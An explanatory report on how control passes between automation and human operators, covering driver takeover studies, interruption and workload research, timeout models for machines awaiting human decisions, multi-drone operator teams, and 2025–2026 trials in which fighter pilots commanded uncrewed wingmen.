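Drivers who had two more seconds started braking one second later, so they used only half the extra time for the manoeuvre. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The difference in acceleration between the two warnings could easily be chance. The difference between automated and manual driving is less likely to be chance, although the manual groups had only 13 drivers in total.

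*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much takeover time changed when researchers varied one factor within a study.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
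|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so takeover time partly reflects how long people think they have. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more in conditions with slower averages. A warning timed for the average driver would therefore leave some drivers far too little time.

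### Acting before understanding

A driver can take control well before understanding the traffic. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 drivers, some of whom read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself. After heavy distraction, 90 per cent had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds and switched off the automation within 7 to 8, which left them in sole control, but they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and speedometer.

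Other measures of awareness give somewhat shorter times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, researchers tested whether drivers anticipated hazards that were still hidden. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those who had taken over four seconds beforehand. Drivers taking over needed at least eight seconds' notice to do as well as those who had never given up control. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds.

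*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 real-road takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. It measures the safety margin as time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

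This does not show that the drivers did worse than the automation would have. Many probably took over because the gap was closing, and it would usually keep closing until the brakes took effect. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, so a collision-avoidance function that switched off with the automation would be unavailable at the most dangerous moment.

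### The same seven seconds in light and heavy traffic

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested whether a fixed warning time suits every situation. Each of their 57 participants took control nine times in a simulator, always with seven seconds' warning, in three densities of traffic and with three levels of mental distraction. As traffic rose from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, drivers had more to take in and fewer places to go, so they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk.

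Liang and colleagues divide the available time into takeover time and a buffer, the time left to complete the manoeuvre. They report that buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best results, and propose adding such a buffer to a prediction of each driver's takeover time. But every warning was seven seconds long, so a buffer of five to six seconds means that the driver reacted within one or two seconds. Drivers who react quickly may perform better for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that slow drivers would do equally well with a longer warning.

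### From drivers to military crews

These times should not be applied directly to military crews. A driver mainly needs to understand the nearby road, which is visible through the windscreen, whereas a drone crew has to learn the airspace clearance, fuel state, lost-link plan and purpose of the mission, mostly from screens. A satellite link can also delay the visible effect of a command by a second or more. The air traffic controllers filmed in London had a more comparable task, and most of the senior ones needed more than three minutes after a handover to understand the traffic fully.

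A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 680 metres in the average driver's takeover time, though a trained fighter pilot who is already watching the instruments may react faster than a distracted driver.

The direction of these effects probably carries over from drivers to crews more reliably than their size does. Alerts with sound should help drone operators too, as should advance notice. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, so trials that repeat a transfer may make crews look better prepared than they would be in service.

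### Interruptions in the middle of a task

A request to take control also interrupts whatever the receiver is doing. In *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan (2006) gave 50 people computer tasks and introduced a second task either during the first or between tasks. When interrupted during a task, people took 3 to 27 per cent longer, made twice as many errors and were 31 to 106 per cent more annoyed than when interrupted between tasks.

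Even a short interruption can make someone lose their place in a procedure. Erik Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 people repeat a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled how often they did the wrong step next, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The participants were not military crews, but a landing checklist or weapon release procedure also has a fixed order, and a crew that loses its place may skip a step without noticing.

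Letting people choose when to respond to an interruption reduces errors but may delay their response. In a 2002 experiment with 36 people, Daniel McFarlane found that participants generally performed well when they could decide when to handle an interruption. Those who had to respond immediately dealt with interruptions promptly but made more mistakes. Saget, Legras and Coppin, in *Cooperative Ground Operator Interface for the Next Generation of UVS*, describe a drone interface that an operator could tell, "Do not disturb me for the next two minutes". A military version would need a list of events, such as an engine failure, that override the request.

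### Sudden rises and falls in workload

The demands just before a transfer can also affect how well a person handles it. In *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance*, Luz-Eugenia Cox-Fuenzalida (2007) suddenly changed the workload of people doing a monitoring task. Their performance fell after both increases and decreases in workload, possibly because people keep using a strategy that suited the earlier pace.

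Shannon Devlin and colleagues (2020) found a more encouraging result with simulated drone control, as their title indicates: *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload Can Improve Multitasking Performance*. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to defend a general rule that changes in workload are harmful. In a handover, the receiver must also catch up on a situation that someone or something else has been managing, a difficulty neither experiment tested.

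Saget and colleagues argue that a drone interface should become simpler as the mission becomes more demanding. In quiet periods, they want the operator to do more than give yes-or-no approvals, so that the operator keeps track of events. They did not test this proposal. The extra work would also need limits, since it could tire a crew during a quiet night shift, before the busy part of the mission.

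### Automation that responds to workload

Glenn Wilson and colleagues at the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory trained a neural network to recognise high workload from physiological signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, in order to decide when an operator needs help. In an early laboratory experiment with several flight-related tasks, the system relieved participants of two tasks whenever it detected overload. Tracking errors fell by 44 per cent, and errors in managing simulated fuel tanks fell by 33 per cent.

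In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Chris Russell (2007) then tested the method on a simulated drone mission. Participants had to examine radar images and choose targets before their drones reached the weapon release point. When the network detected overload, the system slowed the drones to give the operator more time. Performance improved by about 50 per cent.

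Slowing the drones would help almost any busy operator, so comparing that help with no help reveals little about the value of good timing. Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser (2009) made a more useful comparison in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. In one condition, participants received an automatic target-recognition aid regardless of their performance. In another, they received it only if they had been missing changes on a map. Participants detected changes better and reported lower workload in the second condition. This method also needed no sensors on the operator, which would make it easier to use in service, but it could respond only after performance had begun to decline.

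### How long a machine should wait for an answer

A machine that asks an operator for a decision must also decide what to do if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, modelled this problem after their own software handled it badly. In 2000, their research group used software assistants to manage meetings. At first the assistants waited indefinitely for answers, leaving colleagues sitting in meeting rooms. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which an assistant acted alone. One assistant then mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time.

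The model weighs the quality of the person's decision against the cost of delay. Suppose the machine asks a person and can act by itself at any moment. Let *r* be the response rate, the chance per second that a person who has not yet answered will do so. Let *A* be the human advantage, meaning how much better the person's decision would be than the machine's, and let *W*(*t*) be the total cost of waiting until time *t*. Waiting a little longer brings an expected gain of *rA* per second and costs *W*′(*t*) per second, where *W*′ is the rate at which the waiting cost is rising. If that cost rises ever faster, the machine should take the decision back at the time *T* when

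*rA* = *W*′(*T*)

This condition follows from differentiating Scerri and colleagues' formula for the expected value of asking and later taking control back.

With a response rate of 0.1 per second, a human advantage of 0.4 and a waiting cost of 0.002*t*², the expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04 per second. The waiting cost rises by 0.004*t* per second, which equals the gain at 10 seconds. The table compares other deadlines.

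| Deadline | Chance of an answer in time | Net benefit over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 39% | 0.12 |
| 10 seconds | 63% | 0.15 |
| 20 seconds | 86% | 0.11 |
| 30 seconds | 95% | 0.06 |
| None | 100% | 0 |

With no deadline, the machine always gets the better decision, but the delays cancel out the whole benefit. If the operator is busy and the response rate halves, the best deadline falls to five seconds, because each extra second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer. If the human advantage doubles instead, the best deadline rises to 20 seconds.

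In some cases, the machine should never take the decision back. If the loss from waiting were a steady 0.03 per second, the expected gain of 0.04 would exceed it however long the machine had already waited. Scerri and colleagues point out that this can be true even when the total loss could become large.

The constant response rate is the least realistic part of the example. Hardly anyone answers in the first second, and someone who hasn't answered after a minute may not have noticed the request. With a realistic rate, a designer has to compare the total value of each deadline. Otherwise the machine might stop waiting during the first second, when the response rate is still close to zero. Scerri and colleagues' users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device, so the software had to change its plan when they moved. The equivalent for a drone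 operator might be switching from watching the map to guiding a weapon.

The machine can also give the operator more time to respond. A meeting assistant could postpone the meeting, and a drone could circle. The extra time is most valuable when the operator is moderately likely to respond, because an operator who will probably answer soon doesn't need it and one who probably won't answer wouldn't use it. One early assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it didn't account for how each delay inconvenienced everyone else.

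The switching model of Banik and Hovakimyan leaves out this wait. Mirsky and colleagues still recommend transfer-of-control strategies of this kind as a basis for deciding when an AI agent should act, ask for information or return control. Choosing the numbers would be the difficult part for a weapon system. Engineers can estimate a response rate from trials, but someone has to judge how much worse a wrong decision is than a late one.

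### Applying the rule to a mission

At weapon release, humans can have a very large advantage over the machine, and what the machine does at the deadline matters more than when the deadline falls. If no one has answered by then, the machine should hold fire. Patriot's automatic mode instead fired unless an operator intervened. A unit should also avoid changing crews once the release procedure has begun, since the receiving crew might repeat or omit a step.

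A new threat can leave too little time to ask the crew. If the penalty for waiting in the example rose ten times as fast, to 0.02*t², the deadline would be one second, and few people could even look at the display in that time. The machine should start an evasive manoeuvre it has already been cleared to make, tell the crew, and offer control back once the vehicle is stable. The workload of a pilot directing uncrewed wingmen is also likely to jump when a threat appears, so it is a poor time to hand over anything else.

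A crew knows about a landing well in advance. A drone flying at 35 metres a second covers 525 metres in the 15 seconds that distracted drivers needed to check their mirrors and speed, and more than six kilometres in the three minutes that the London controllers needed. The handoff should therefore come before the approach begins, with enough time for the receiving crew to check the settings and refuse control if something is wrong.

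Before an expected loss of link, such as a flight behind a mountain, the deadline is when the signal will disappear. The response rate then drops to zero, so waiting longer can only do harm. The crew should approve the stored plan while they can still change it. If the link may fail earlier than forecast, the software should request approval earlier.

### Early on a forecast or late on need

The main argument for an early handover is that it gives the receiver time to understand the situation and finish the current task. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that simulates the vehicle's plan to find situations the automation could not handle. The software could then warn the person sooner or find a route that avoids the handover. The paper describes a driving study but reports no results. Scheduled transfers,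 such as those at the motorway exits that Tan and Zhang study in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, need no such forecast.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. Takeovers generally went better when drivers had more time, but worse when the time was unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. The review gives no single best figure because recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different speeds and used different measures of success.

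Forecasts can also be wrong. Suppose an early handover takes one unit of effort whether or not it proves necessary, and a rushed late one takes eight units but happens only when needed. Handing over early then takes less effort on average if the chance of needing it is above one in eight. But at a chance of one in five, four out of five early handovers would be unnecessary, and a crew that noticed might stop preparing properly for them.

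A late handover avoids these unnecessary transfers and uses the latest information. It is reasonable if the vehicle can safely wait, for instance by circling, or if the automation can handle the emergency. Otherwise the receiver has to take over the whole task just when the automation has reached its limits.

When automation switches according to workload, the operator may not be able to predict it, and an overloaded operator is poorly placed to notice that a mode has changed. Saget and colleagues stress that operators need to anticipate what a system will do, including how it will interact with them. Switching could also become a cycle in which automation takes over a task, workload falls, the system hands the task back, and workload rises again.

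Designers can reduce repeated switching between operator and software by setting a lower workload threshold for returning a task than for taking it, and by requiring a minimum time between switches. The software might also take a minor task from an overloaded operator immediately and announce that it has done so, but return the task only when the operator accepts. The operator would still need a way to refuse the first switch if they disagreed with it.

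The choice between an early and a late handover is less stark if the warning comes before the transfer. A system could warn the crew as soon as a handover looked likely, update the forecast, and transfer control at the next break between tasks. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested an intermediate step in which the driver monitors the automation before taking full control. For a drone, the receiving crew could watch the aircraft's data while the automation kept flying. If the forecast danger did not appear, the crew would have lost some time but would not have had to take control and give it back.

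## Experiments on moving vehicles from one operator to another

Drivers in the takeover studies had only one car to take back. An operator who already supervises several drones and accepts another from a colleague has to learn about the new one while still watching the others, any of which may need attention.

Teams transfer vehicles despite this drawback for several reasons. One operator may have more alerts than they can answer while a colleague has none. A drone may fly behind a hill, where only another station can reach it by radio, or a search drone may find something that a weapons specialist must handle. An operator may also fall ill or go off shift. There is usually time for a briefing at the end of a shift, but an overloaded operator may not have time to give one.

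### How many vehicles one person can manage

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can manage. The basic formula uses neglect time (*NT*), which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (*IT*), which is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level:

fan-out = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the operator can serve four other vehicles while the first runs unattended, so fan-out is 5.

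Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (*WT*), during which a vehicle needs attention but does not get it:

fan-out = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each vehicle waits nine seconds before the operator notices that it needs help, fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 24 + 1, or 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell count the time an operator spends reorienting after switching vehicles as interaction time, not waiting time. Nine seconds of reorientation at each contact would raise interaction time to 24 seconds and again give a fan-out of 3.5. They also cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five vehicles would keep this operator busy all the time, so staying within 70 per cent would limit the operator to 3.5 vehicles too.

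Waiting time also includes time in a queue. Adding queue time to the formula is questionable because the operator is working on another vehicle while one queues, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The formula's result may therefore be too low when queues are long. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not as a prediction.

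Twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four drones in a simulated strike mission. In the busier sessions, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for attention cut the estimate of how many drones one operator could control by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 72 per cent of the waiting in those sessions. Operators struggled most with software that flagged future busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they kept rearranging the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this comparison is tentative. But a team that transfers a drone to another operator only when the first one asks for help would miss much of the waiting, because the first operator doesn't know that the drone needs attention.

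The formula also helps determine when a transfer is worthwhile. In the example without waiting, each vehicle needs 15 seconds of attention every 75 seconds. Six vehicles would need 90 seconds in that time, so the operator would fall steadily behind. If handing one over takes 20 seconds of talking, the operator who gives it up recovers that time after about 100 seconds, so it makes little sense to transfer a vehicle because of a burst of work that will end sooner.

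### Assigned vehicles and shared pools

In a shared pool, any operator can serve any vehicle, so control can move between operators without a formal handoff. In theory, this shortens waits, as a single line for several bank counters does. Suppose requests arrive at random, take 15 seconds on average and keep each of two operators busy 80 per cent of the time. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, the average wait is 60 seconds if each operator has a separate queue and about 27 seconds if they share one.

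Experiments with people have found much less benefit. Pairs of people used simulated robots to search for disaster victims in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) and *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012). Teams of three in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* (Cummings and Mekdeci, 2009) had to identify unknown contacts and then send either aid or a strike. Pairs in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023) could send robots to each other.

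| Experiment | Teams | Division of vehicles | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 60 pairs, 24 robots | 12 each, or all 24 shared | No significant difference in victims found |
| Gao and colleagues | 24 pairs, 24 robots | 12 each, or all 24 shared | No significant difference in victims found or missed, but lower workload with sharing |
| Cummings and Mekdeci | 10 teams of three, 9 vehicles | Three of one type each, or one of each type | Faster overall with one type each |
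| Miyauchi and colleagues | 26 pairs, 20 robots | Separate groups, with or without exchanges | Scores not necessarily higher with exchanges, but less total travel |

The result for the 60 pairs comes from McDonald's *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), which reports that automatic route planning made a clear difference to the number of victims found. Other accounts of this work are no more favourable to sharing. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) calls the effects of team organization "equivocal", and *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* reports a marginal advantage for assigned robots, which searched more area but did not find more victims. These papers describe the same design and probably many of the same pairs, so they are not independent confirmations.

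One reason for the weak effect is that the robots seldom needed help. A shared pool is most useful when one operator has a rush of work and the other is free, but Wang, Lewis and Chien found in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* that the self-navigating robots explored just as much without human help.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 30 pairs with a shared pool of robots split the robots between them, 11 controlled all of them jointly, and seven mixed the two approaches. The joint pairs found more victims than those who split the robots, but eight of the 11 joint pairs had automatic route planning, compared with three of the 12 that split. Based on the averages for each kind of route planning, that imbalance alone would lead the joint pairs to find about 1.7 more victims. The joint pairs also found more victims per square metre in an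 analysis that took route planning into account, so sharing may have helped a little. But the pairs chose their own methods, and more capable pairs may have preferred to work jointly.

The lower workload in the other search experiment is better evidence for a pool, because the experimenters decided which pairs would share. Gao, Cummings and Solovey analyzed that experiment more fully in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. They found that with a pool, the busier member of each pair reported less workload and the two members' individual scores differed more. They think this suggests that the stronger partner was helping the weaker one. It could also mean that one partner had stopped trying, a risk they include in their computer model of the task. Pairs with a pool also talked for 178 seconds per 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs with assigned robots.

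In the model, sharing robots helped mainly when work arrived unevenly or one operator was much slower. When work arrived evenly, assigning robots to individual operators could balance the load better, especially if one partner was putting in less effort.

### Vehicles sent twice and contacts left waiting

Shared work can also confuse people about who is doing what. In the search experiment with 60 pairs, Wang and colleagues report that people who shared a pool of robots deleted nearly half of the victim marks they made, compared with about 16 per cent for people with assigned robots. Pairs who shared robots and planned routes by hand also left an average of 4.26 of their 24 robots without a route (the paper's discussion gives 3.13). Overload could explain this just as well as sharing could, since earlier participants had been at or beyond their limit with 12 robots each.

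Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, counted duplicated work more directly by reanalysing the data from Cummings and Mekdeci's teams of three, who dealt with 16 contacts per session. In specialist teams, each operator controlled all three vehicles of one type (scouting, rescue or attack). In generalist teams, each operator controlled one vehicle of each type and could take on any contact.

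| Average per session | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles sent to the same contact | 9.75 | 16.65 |
| Two operators trying to perform the task at the same contact | 0 | 3.40 |

The first row probably overstates the mistakes. Each contact needed a scout and then a second vehicle, which operators could send before the scout arrived, so some specialists may have sent it early on purpose. The second row is clearer evidence of confusion, and it shows no cases among specialists.

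Contacts also went unserved while vehicles were idle. In one episode, an operator called Charlie sent vehicles to four contacts that colleagues had already claimed. Charlie then had three idle vehicles and a colleague had two, but nobody had sent a vehicle to contact 5. Gao and colleagues give no total for such cases, though they found that contacts waited less time in sessions with more chat messages.

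According to *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork* (Gao and Cummings, 2014), the same rule can cause both kinds of error. In the paper's model, an operator takes a contact if they believe their own free vehicle is closer than anyone else's. In this invented case, Alpha's and Bravo's drones are both free, but Alpha's is actually 3 kilometres from the contact and Bravo's is 2 kilometres away.

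| Alpha's belief about Bravo's drone | Bravo's belief about Alpha's drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free, 2 km away | Free, 3 km away | Bravo's drone goes |
| Busy | Free, 3 km away | Both go |
| Free, 2 km away | Free, 1 km away | Neither goes |

Operators need current information about each other's vehicles. Telling them to follow the rule more carefully would not help, because everyone already follows it correctly each time.

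Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested two ways of showing teams which contacts had been claimed, using 24 new generalist teams. One turned a contact white and shrank it as soon as someone sent a vehicle to it. The other listed the contacts that nobody had claimed. With neither aid, a team took an average of 292 seconds to finish with a contact. With both, it took 242 seconds, and chat fell from about 14 messages a session to five. The white symbols greatly reduced duplicated work, while the list alone hardly did, because people had to match its numbers to the map. But teams were slightly faster with only the list than with only the symbols. The list helped teams spot forgotten contacts, and the white symbols hid the colours that showed whether a contact was friendly.

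The general advantage of specialist teams is less certain than Gao and colleagues suggest. They report a test statistic of 1.484 for it and a probability of less than one in a hundred. A statistic that large would arise by chance about one time in four, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. They also report that generalist teams coped better when contacts arrived in bursts, as expected if any free operator can help.

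### IMPACT and OFFSET

Two large US programmes tested how one person could direct many vehicles, but they recorded little about passing vehicles between people. One was IMPACT, a control station developed by the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners. The operator chose a "play", such as inspecting a building, and software proposed which vehicle should go and by what route. In evaluations, 12 simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defended a base, and one person was responsible for all of them while the software divided them among tasks.

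DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme to develop robot swarms for small infantry units in cities. Julie Adams and colleagues (2025) describe its field exercises in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* At Fort Campbell in 2021, one "swarm commander" directed up to 110 drones and 30 ground vehicles, along with simulated ones. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, often passed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

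This does not contradict a fan-out of four or five, because the basic formula assumes that each vehicle needs separate attention, whereas the OFFSET commander gave orders to groups and the software chose the individual vehicles. With group orders, a second commander taking over half the swarm would need to know which orders were still running and which vehicles the software might move between groups. Otherwise, one commander's next order could take vehicles that the other was relying on.

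### Who decides on a reassignment

None of these experiments compared operators, a leader and an algorithm as decision-makers on the same task, though there is some evidence for and against each of the three.

In Miyauchi and colleagues' experiment, the operators decided for themselves whether to transfer robots. Each steered a leader robot with a group of followers, and some tasks needed more followers than one group had. An operator could ask for a number of followers, either aloud or through the interface, and the partner could refuse the handoff or choose how many to send. Pairs who could not exchange robots had to bring both groups to the larger tasks, which helps explain why exchanges reduced travel. In the shared pool used by Gao and colleagues, operators instead took any robot that their partner was not steering, and had to talk to each other if both wanted the same one.

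Operators know their own workload and plans but seldom know everyone else's. A leader can settle the conflicts this causes. When Alpha and Bravo both claimed contact 1 in one of the three-person teams, Charlie told Bravo to take it because Bravo was closer, and sent Alpha to contact 2. Nobody had appointed Charlie as leader, and Charlie also had three vehicles to run. An appointed leader with no vehicles could watch the whole team, but the team would have one fewer operator.

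Software can compare distances and workloads across a team much faster than people can. However, Cummings and Mitchell's scheduling software sometimes removed one clash and created another. Gao and colleagues' search experiment also tested prompts to switch to another robot after 30 seconds with one. Pairs with assigned robots took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim without prompts and 88 seconds with them. When the software also forced a switch five seconds after the prompt, the average rose to 129 seconds, possibly because people lost their place. The software picked the next robot at random, so a better algorithm might have done less harm. It switched operators only between robots they already controlled and did not transfer any robot to another operator.

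A sensible arrangement would have software propose a transfer and the gaining operator accept it. A leader would settle disagreements between operators about priorities. The losing operator should normally agree too, but an operator who has collapsed or lost their link cannot. For those cases, the team needs to choose a receiving station with enough spare capacity beforehand. In the earlier example, three operators with four vehicles each would each be busy 80 per cent of the time. Losing one operator would leave the others with six vehicles each, one more than even the basic formula allows.

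### From simulated searches to combat

Operators duplicate work when they cannot see what their colleagues have claimed. This finding is the most likely to carry over to combat, because the duplication results from missing information, which military teams also face. Jamming and radio silence would probably make the problem worse. The rates are much less likely to carry over, because most participants were students or other civilians, and 20 of the 24 pairs in the experiment by Gao and colleagues had never met. A trained crew would have standard calls for claiming a target.

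Mistakes in the search tasks also had unusually mild consequences. Robots that nobody was steering could usually keep exploring on their own, and a duplicated trip wasted only time. In combat, two operators might fire at the same target, or each might leave an approaching drone to the other. The simulations also didn't include vehicles being shot down, which would have changed the number of vehicles per person without warning.

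Operators took a robot from the pool with a single click and faced no mismatched levers or stored altitudes like those at Nogales and in Nevada. They also sat safely at desks with nothing else to control. A fighter pilot who directs an uncrewed wingman, as in a 2026 trial with an F-22, must also fly an aircraft, so fan-out calculated from a desk experiment would be too high for that pilot.

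## Live trials of control shared between crews and uncrewed vehicles

Live trials test shared control with real vehicles and real radio links, but armed forces and manufacturers mostly announce them in press releases without publishing the measurements. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed wingman in flight. Public accounts describe the manoeuvres in general terms but omit the number of commands, the drone's response times and how long the pilot had control.

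### An F-22 pilot takes control of a YFQ-44A

The YFQ-44A, built by Anduril, is one of the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. An Anduril spokesperson told Janes that on its first flight an operator launched it by pressing a button, then supervised while it followed its route and landed. Nobody flies the YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle, so taking control of it means taking over supervisory control while the onboard software keeps flying.

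The drone and the F-22 took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and joined up in the air. According to Anduril, the F-22 pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan over a tactical data link (Σταύρου, *YFQ-44A «Fury»*, 2026). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot's commands as "high-level directives", which the drone's software interpreted and carried out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

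| Function | Who had it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the drone's tasks | F-22 pilot | Announced |
| Flying the drone | Onboard software | Announced |
| Launching it and supervising its landing | Probably ground operators | Inferred from earlier flights |
| Recalling it or overriding the F-22 pilot | Unknown | Not disclosed |

The inference about ground operators is based on the Experimental Operations Unit, an Air Force unit that helped with the October flight. Janes reports that in an earlier exercise the unit's operators uploaded mission plans, started the YFQ-44A's automatic taxi and take-off, and gave it tasks in the air. One of them probably controlled the drone before and after the F-22 pilot did. The coverage describes neither transfer, so it is unclear whether the pilot handed control back, a ground operator seized it, or it reverted when the plan ended.

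It is also unclear whether the ground operator gave up control at all. If the operator could still send the drone a new plan, then in the terms of Mercier and colleagues, the operator had pre-emptability and the F-22 pilot had no control guarantee. That would be a sensible precaution in a first test, but the pilot would need to know when an order from the ground had replaced one from the cockpit. Otherwise, the pilot might mistake the drone's response to the ground order for a malfunction.

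A new mission plan can also make changes the sender did not intend. In the 2016 Nevada accident, a crew edited one heading but also sent the aircraft a minimum altitude they had not noticed. If an F-22 pilot's plan replaces the entire old plan, it may also replace the lost-link route. An engineer could check this on the ground, but a pilot in the air would need a display of the differences between the two plans.

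The pilot may also have to know which software is receiving the orders. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew with mission software from two companies. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) describes how the aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind became active for a series of test tasks. Control passed between two programs on one aircraft. The programs might respond differently to the same order to patrol an area, and a pilot who had trained with one could misread the other's behaviour.

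Similar drones have since flown in formation under Hivemind, as Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. When a pilot takes one drone out of a formation, the plan for the others changes, so their software must also register the transfer.

The October flight, in which combat was simulated, also did not settle whether a fighter pilot who takes control of the drone also takes over the authority to approve firing. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command emphasized that humans had kept oversight of weapon release. If a ground operator kept control of the weapons while a fighter pilot chose the drone's tasks, responsibility would be divided as it was in the Patriot engagements.

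### Tablets and longer radio links

F-22 pilots had already practised on the MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for the new aircraft. The first flight was over a Nevada test range on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The pilot sent commands from a tablet, and a computing module on the F-22 helped carry them, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

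General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes an exercise, announced in February 2026, in which the pilot could move the drone's waypoints, order tactical manoeuvres, and assign it to a combat air patrol or to engage an airborne threat. A manoeuvre ends within seconds, but a patrol continues until someone cancels it, so a crew that takes over the drone later has to know about the patrol.

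In 2026 a group including the Air Force and the software company Autonodyne demonstrated command of an MQ-20 from an F-35, also at Edwards. Singsit (2026), in *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*, reports that the demonstration included a data link that works beyond line of sight. Such a link would let a pilot command a drone behind a mountain or over the horizon, but it can add delay. If it ran through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, sending a command and receiving confirmation would take about half a second, plus any delay in the equipment.

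A half-second delay hardly matters for a patrol order, but it matters more during a transfer because the pilot's screen cannot show that the drone has accepted a new controller until the confirmation arrives. If the confirmation is lost, the pilot may believe the transfer failed when it succeeded. Live trials also include the signal dropouts that occur when an aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna. A simulator can easily reproduce an average delay, but it reproduces these dropouts only if someone has programmed them.

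### Pilots' workload

All these F-22 flights paired one fighter with one drone, but in service a pilot may have several. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, cites past proposals for three to eight drones per crewed fighter and notes that the Air Force's current expectation is unclear.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators' ability to do everything required of them. He was speaking of operators in general, but he said of the new drones that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wants software to reduce a complex battle to a few simple, largely intuitive decisions.

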